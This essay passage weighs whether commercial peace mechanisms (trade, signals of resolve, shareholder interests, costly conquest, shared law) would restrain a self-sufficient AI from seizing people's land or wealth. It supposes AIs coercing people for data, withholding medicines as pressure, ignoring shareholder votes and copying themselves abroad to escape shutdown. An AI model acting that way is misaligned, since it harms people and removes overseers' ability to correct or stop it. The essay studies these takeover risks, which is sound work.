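Some training needs no new human examples, because a program can check whether the model has succeeded. The model tries a task many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *K2-Horizon* reports using this method to train its largest model in web search, office work and scientific reasoning, among other skills.

People can also leave the choice of tasks to the model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes short programs and sets itself three kinds of problem about them. For a program that doubles a number and adds 1, it might have to:

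- work out the output, 9, from the input, 4
- work out an input that would give 9
- write the program after seeing that 1 becomes 3 and 4 becomes 9

A computer runs the code to check each answer. This is a form of self-play, in which a system learns from challenges it sets for itself. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way from the rules alone, without human games. The model in *Absolute Zero*, however, had already learned from ordinary text before it began self-play.

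Mathematics has a similar check in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind translated about a million human-written problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. Lean checks proofs without human judgement, but it does not assess whether a theorem is worth proving.

A model can also learn from another model's answers, a method called distillation. *K2-Horizon*'s smallest model learned from several teacher models in its last stage of training. Distillation spreads abilities that some model already has, so it does more to reduce the number of developers who need human data than to add new knowledge.

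A self-sufficient AI would get much of the feedback it needed from the physical world, such as whether a power station runs or a chip works. It might still lack the unwritten know-how of factory workers until it learned this from them or by experiment.

### What human judgement costs in 2026

AI companies pay people to define good work because no program can run a legal memo or an advertisement to see whether it works. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the data company Mercor, describes hundreds of people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer good.

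This market is growing fast. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from companies that build AI models (The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). In November, investors valued the company at $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has a financial interest in this claim, but Mercor's revenue supports it so far.

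Pay for AI training work varies widely. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour (PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026), while the median advertised rate across all such work is $50 an hour (AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Typical hourly rates for experts in law, medicine and finance range from $24 on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest-paying (AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*).

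High rates have not given these workers much bargaining power. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, but only about 30,000 work in a given week. The feature follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost work to AI and then took a job training it. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and Mercor later cancelled it. Samsung's chip workers could win large bonuses because the company could not easily replace them, but Mercor can usually find someone else.

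The share of revenue that goes to the experts may also fall. They receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after such direct costs, to rise from 33 percent this spring to 56 percent in 2030. Some researchers think that simulated workplaces, where AI agents practise tasks and a program scores their work, could replace some human feedback. Mercor has bought Deeptune, a company that builds these simulations.

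Owners of large archives can bargain as a single seller. The biggest reported deals are News Corp's with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, and with Meta, worth up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year (Everything-PR's *AI licensing tracker* (2026)).

All of these sums are small next to the cost of computing. Mercor's annualized revenue was $2 billion in June, while OpenAI's computing commitments, as of November 2025, averaged about $175 billion a year. AI companies therefore have to pay relatively little for human data, but this comparison does not measure how much they would lose without it.

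### What people could withhold

Suppliers of gas or rare earths can stop deliveries, and the buyer eventually runs out, but a buyer of data can keep it, because training does not use it up and copies are almost free. Meta can use News Corp's current articles in its AI products and its archives for training, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. If the two companies fell out, News Corp could stop supplying new articles, but it could not remove the old ones from a trained model. A court could order Meta to delete the model and the archive, but the order would have no effect on an AI that courts could not control. A company can also keep using experts' work, such as a lawyer's list of criteria, long after it has stopped paying the experts.

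New data is also difficult to withhold. People produce it whenever they talk to a chatbot, post a photograph or drive past a camera, and they would have to give up useful things to stop. One person's refusal makes almost no difference. When an AI company estimates which of two answers people prefer, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of people it observes. If one person in a million refuses, the error grows by 0.00005 percent. If half refuse at random, it grows by 41 percent, and if 99 percent refuse, it becomes ten times as large. Only a huge boycott would do much damage, and each member would be tempted to leave it.

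The value of this data depends on the AI's goals. An AI that serves people has to keep learning what they want, because tastes, laws and circumstances change. This need could last as long as people do, but such an AI already has a better reason not to attack them. An AI with other goals would need to predict people only while they could help or obstruct it. A lawyer's judgement, for example, is valuable to AI companies because human clients pay for legal work and human judges decide cases. If people no longer mattered as workers, customers or possible enemies, most data about them would lose its value.

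An AI that still wanted human data would need living people, but not many of them. With a random sample of 1,000 people, it could estimate the share of a population that prefers one thing to another to within about 3 percentage points, whether the population is a million or eight billion. The people would not have to be rich or free, because an AI that controlled their food and homes could make them answer questions, or could record everything they did.

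An AI that wanted fresh human data would have some reason to keep more people, because a small sample misses rare knowledge and unusual opinions, just as a model's output can miss rare cases. Coercion would also spoil some of the data, because people who fear punishment often hide what they think. To learn how people live when nobody controls them, the AI would have to leave some of them alone.

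## Which reasons for peace outlast the need for people

AI may stop needing people's work, repairs, purchases and data at different times. Once it needs none of them, the simplest reason for peace is gone. But parts of commercial peace theory rest on third parties, property or law, which might restrain even an AI that had no use for people.

### Trade forgone

An AI that gains nothing from people loses no trade with them by attacking, but it could still lose trade with other AIs. If several AIs bought chips, energy and repairs from one another, a war against people might damage the power lines and ports they all used.

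*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) models how trade among many states affects who attacks whom. In the model, a state attacks together with some of its allies, and the victim's allies that have not joined the attack help defend it. The attackers win if they are stronger than the defenders by more than a factor γ, which is above 1 when defending is easier than attacking. A network of alliances is stable if no attack would succeed, no new alliance would make one succeed, and every alliance is worth its small cost.

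Without trade, no network of alliances among three or more countries is stable. Suppose five countries stand in a ring, and each has an alliance with its two neighbours. If countries 3 and 5 became allies, country 3 could attack country 1 with help from 2, 4 and 5. Country 1 would be alone, because 2 and 5 were its only allies. The ring is therefore safe only if country 1 can hold off all four others. But a country that strong doesn't need allies and will drop them.

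Trade gives countries a reason to keep allies they don't need for defence, so a victim has more defenders. It also discourages partners from joining an attack. If two attackers would split a gain of 10 units equally, one that would lose 6 units of trade with the victim will not take part. If all countries are equally strong, each has *d* trading partners, and none will attack a partner, the network is stable when the defenders' advantage, γ, is at least (*d* + 1)/(*d* − 1). The required advantage is 2 with three partners each and about 1.2 with ten.

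The historical record fits this. Between 1820 and 1959 there were 0.00056 wars a year for each pair of countries, and between 1960 and 2000 there were 0.00005. The average country had 2.5 alliances before 1950 and 10.5 afterwards, and the later alliances lasted much longer. Jackson and Nei accept that nuclear weapons appeared, incomes rose and democracy spread over the same period. Their estimates for the start of new wars also lose statistical significance once they account for repeated observations of the same pair.

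If people offer AIs nothing, they are like a country with no trade. No AI loses business if another conquers them, so none has a commercial reason to be their ally. Protection would have to come from an AI that still needs people. Suppose AI A could gain 10 units by taking people's land, but it buys chips worth 15 units to it from AI B, which earns its income from human customers. If B would stop selling to A after an attack, A does better to leave people alone. In Mooney's (2014) interview *Matthew O. Jackson*, Jackson gives a similar example among states, the American defence of Kuwait in the first Gulf War to protect oil supplies. A's restraint ends when B no longer needs human customers or A finds another chip supplier.

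Even if no AI needed people, a war could accidentally disrupt trade among AIs. If that trade were worth 100 units a year, a war that halved it for three months would cost 12.5 units, more than the land was worth to A. A war that halved it for one month would cost only about 4, so this deterrent is weakest against an AI that can win quickly.

### Signals of resolve

Gartzke and colleagues think economic ties keep the peace mainly by letting governments show they are willing to fight. In their signalling model, country B can cut off trade before country A makes its demand. If B is ready to fight, it expects to lose the trade anyway, so it gives up little by ending it early. If B would rather accept bad terms than fight, it wants to keep the trade. A therefore treats a cut-off as evidence that B will fight, and makes a better offer.

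A signal is informative only if a bluffer would lose more by sending it than it could gain. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 20 units to a determined government and 8 to a bluffing one, and that cutting off trade would win it. If the trade is worth 10 units, cutting it off would gain the determined government 10 and lose the bluffer 2, so only the determined government would do it. If the trade is worth 5, both would do it, and the rival can't tell which kind of government it faces.

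Gartzke and colleagues offer two historical examples. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Germany gave way when the withdrawal of foreign money from Berlin threatened its currency's link to gold. In 1956, the United States sold pounds and threatened to block British access to International Monetary Fund reserves until Britain stopped its attack on Egypt. Britain agreed to a ceasefire within days.

The Suez example is less convincing as a signal of resolve, because the United States risked much less than Britain did. It looks more like pressure from the stronger side. An AI that had stopped needing people could apply the same kind of pressure, for instance by withholding medicines, but this would not show resolve because the AI would lose nothing. People could signal resolve by cutting themselves off from AI despite the great harm to themselves, but this would weaken their bargaining position.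 Gartzke and colleagues compare such a signal to a man who severs his own limb and then has to bargain with an opponent who still has all his limbs.

An AI could send other costly signals that it did not plan to attack, such as destroying some of its chips or letting people inspect its systems. These acts would be believable because the AI values what it gives up, but they have nothing to do with trade. They would also solve a fairly small part of the problem. Signals help when the two sides disagree about who would win or how far each would go, but a self-sufficient AI might attack because everyone could see that it would win.

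### Groups that lose from war

Schneider objects that the signalling model leaves out the firms and investors whose losses are supposed to influence governments. He adds that business doesn't always favour peace. In his model with Günther Schulze, firms that compete with imports oppose military ventures, while exporters accept them until the costs outweigh their gains from a more open economy.

The groups that would object to AI harming people are human employees, human shareholders, and firms with human customers. The employees and these firms disappear as AI stops needing human workers and customers. Shareholders could remain, but they would need enough shares to decide what a firm does.

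Suppose a firm run by AI could make 100 units by clearing a town for a power station, and the residents would lose homes and land worth 40 units to them:

| Residents' share of the firm | Their part of the gain | Their net result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −40 | Other owners |
| 30% | 30 | −10 | Other owners |
| 60% | 60 | +20 | The residents |

In the last row, the power station can go ahead only if the residents agree. In the second row, the residents own a substantial part of the firm and still lose. People in general could gradually end up in that position if AI systems owned property and saved more than people did. Concentrated human ownership would not help either, since a few rich owners might have no stake in the town. All three rows also assume that the firm obeys its shareholders, but an AI willing to fight people would probably be willing to ignore their votes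 too.

### Conquest that does not pay

Angell believed that a conqueror could not profit from a modern economy. The best evidence against him is Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which studies occupations including Nazi rule in Europe, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Liberman concludes that a ruthless invader can profit from an industrial society by suppressing opposition and forcing the population to collaborate.

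During World War II, Germany charged the government of occupied France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the army cost, and spent the money on French goods. According to Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, these payments took 19.5 percent of French GDP in 1940 and 55.5 percent in 1943, not counting looting. French officials collected the money themselves because they thought cooperation was better than violent seizure.

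The strongest reply to Liberman is from the political scientist Stephen Brooks, who argues in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that Liberman's cases are biased towards countries that were easy to subdue, because a country that resists fiercely is less likely to be conquered. Liberman's only case after 1945, Soviet control of Eastern Europe, is also his weakest. In 1988 the Soviet premier received a report that his country was subsidising its Eastern European allies by about $17 billion a year.

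Brooks also thinks that advanced economies have become harder for a conqueror to exploit, even if nobody resists. Skilled people can leave before borders close. Machines lose much of their value without the workers trained to run them. New products need investors willing to take risks, and investors avoid places where a conqueror might confiscate their profits. Production spans many countries, so an invader may capture only one part of a supply chain.

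This argument was never meant to cover every country. Brooks (2007) finds in *Introduction to Producing Security* that the globalisation of production on balance worsens relations among developing countries. According to Dartmouth's *New Books Network Podcast* (2026), Brooks's later book, *The Political Economy of Security* (2026), examines sixteen ways economic factors affect war, civil war and terrorism, and finds that the same factor can help in one place and do harm in another.

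Most of these obstacles exist because a conqueror needs the skills and cooperation of the people it conquers. A self-sufficient AI would supply its own engineering, invention and investment. It would want land, energy, ore and machines, which, unlike workers, cannot flee or refuse to work. Global supply chains would still deter an AI that wanted to seize one country and buy parts from the rest, but not one that could make everything itself.

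The advantage that mobile wealth gave Montesquieu's merchants would pass to the AI, because software can be copied abroad much faster than those merchants could move their money. People trying to seize or shut down an AI could capture its chips and still miss a copy elsewhere.

People could make conquest less profitable by threatening to destroy what the AI wanted. The economics writer Guive Assadi made this point to the AI researcher Daniel Filan, noting that insurgents often do great damage to much stronger enemies (Filan 2026, episode 48 of the podcast AXRP). Filan replied that AIs with more valuable property would have more to lose but might also be much better at protecting it. Such a threat could keep the peace for a while, but it is ordinary deterrence and would work even between parties that had never traded.

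### Contracts and habits

Some writers think that commerce changes how people deal with strangers, and that this matters more for peace than any particular trade. In *The Social Market Roots of Democratic Peace* (2009), the political scientist Michael Mousseau distinguished economies in which most people earn a living through contracts with strangers from those in which they depend on a patron, such as a landlord or local boss. People who live by contract want impartial courts and prosperous strangers to deal with, while people who depend on a patron want their own group to win. Mousseau identified contract-based economies mainly by how much life insurance their citizens held, and found no deadly clash between two of them from 1961 to 2001.

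If Mousseau is right, full automation would weaken people's habit of living by contract. Someone who lived on payments from a government or an AI company would be closer to a patron's client than to a worker with a choice of employers. AIs that traded with one another might live by contract instead, and they would want reliable law, but that law would not necessarily protect people.

### Law that AIs need among themselves

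The economist Robin Hanson thinks shared law would protect people even after robots stop needing their labor. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares preparing for a future with very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell and mostly need the locals to respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to people, people could live comfortably on what they own, whatever the robots want. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson adds that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties, which seems to him safer and easier than trying to prove that an AI's values will never change.

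*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why strong parties might uphold a law that protects weak ones, even if they don't care about them. Under law, most of the powerful commit to siding with the victim of any attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported, and each recruit risks punishment. If the plot succeeds, its members belong to a smaller group that has learned how to rob minorities, and any of them could be the next victim.

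In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi develops the same idea without assuming that AIs will ever want to hire people. This is the main difference from Salib and Goldstein, whose argument for peace depends on trade in labour. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, since they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else's property would then look unsafe, and people would stop working and investing. He told Filan that Russian industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. The comparison is loose, because Russia was also fighting a civil war and the confiscations hit people who were producing goods. Taking property from people who produce nothing would do much less damage.

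AIs might still leave people's wealth alone for fear that their own would be seized next. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth, and AIs could seize it without a fight and divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI with 1 unit would then have 1/(1 − *h*). But if the seizure also adds a probability *p* that the AI will later lose everything in the same way, its expected wealth is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*), so the AI gains only if *p* is smaller than *h*. If people own half of all wealth, AIs would need to think the seizure raised their own risk by more than 50 percentage points to hold back. If people own 1 percent, a rise of more than 1 point is enough.

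By this reasoning, people are safer owning a small part of a rich economy than most of it. As their share of wealth shrank, their shareholder votes would count for less, but they would also be less worth robbing. The calculation leaves out land that an AI badly wants and people refuse to sell, and it holds only if the AI believes that *p* is above zero.

### Who counts as next

Filan doubted that AIs would see themselves in people's position, because AIs that still did useful work could agree to cut out only those who did none. Assadi answered that today's useful AIs will also become obsolete and will then want to keep their savings. He asked why, if engineers could keep old AIs useful by upgrading them, they could not upgrade people too. Filan thought upgrading AIs would be easier, because engineers can record and inspect their workings. Assadi's answer also depends on continued AI progress.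 The last generation of AIs would have no successors to fear, and if it held most of the power, the worries of older AIs would not stop it from cutting people out.

The more serious reply is that societies have often protected property among their members while taking it from outsiders. In 1850 American courts enforced contracts and land titles for white citizens while the law treated more than three million people as property. Slaveholders did not conclude that their own rights were at risk, and it took a civil war to end slavery. The settlers who took Native land after the fur trade also continued to trust their own titles.

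Assadi thinks that removing the Cherokees in the 1830s harmed the United States by giving other tribes less reason to trust its offers. That may be true, but the loss of trust was among tribes, and white Americans went on buying land and building farms. Assadi also argues that rational seizures mostly happen between groups that do not share a legal system, as when Europeans destroyed the small, isolated society of Tasmania. But enslaved Americans lived under the same courts as their owners, and those courts helped keep them enslaved.

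These cases show that Hanson's argument depends on whom the law protects, though they do not refute it. In the calculation, a clear line between people and AIs would bring *p* close to zero, and even 1 percent of the world's wealth would then be worth taking. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* makes the same point and recommends a great variety of robots, mixtures of robot and human, and one law for all of them. Assadi also thinks people are safest if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually, and in greatest danger if a single powerful AI society appears suddenly. He puts the chance of a rapid explosion in AI software at 5 to 10 percent.

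This advice conflicts with some other proposals. Goldstein suggests a separate territory for AI systems, which would draw the kind of line that makes people easy to single out. Salib and Goldstein's special duties for AIs, such as a ban on copying themselves, would do the same to a lesser degree. Those duties may be necessary while people are trying to keep AI under control, but each one makes it easier for AIs to think of people as a separate class under different laws.

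A self-sufficient AI would therefore leave the five mechanisms in very different conditions:

| Mechanism | What it requires | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade forgone | Each side gains from dealing with the other | Not between AI and people. It may last among AIs if attacking people would cost them trade with one another |
| Signals of resolve | A loss that a bluffer would not accept | Not through trade with people. An AI could still give up something else it values |
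| Groups that lose from war | People who own enough of the AI economy to influence its decisions | Only while ownership is widespread and AI firms obey their owners |
| Conquest that yields little | Wealth that depends on willing workers | No, because land, energy and machines do not |
| Habits and institutions | A law that AIs need among themselves and that also covers people | Possibly, if no single AI dominates and AIs do not treat people as outsiders |
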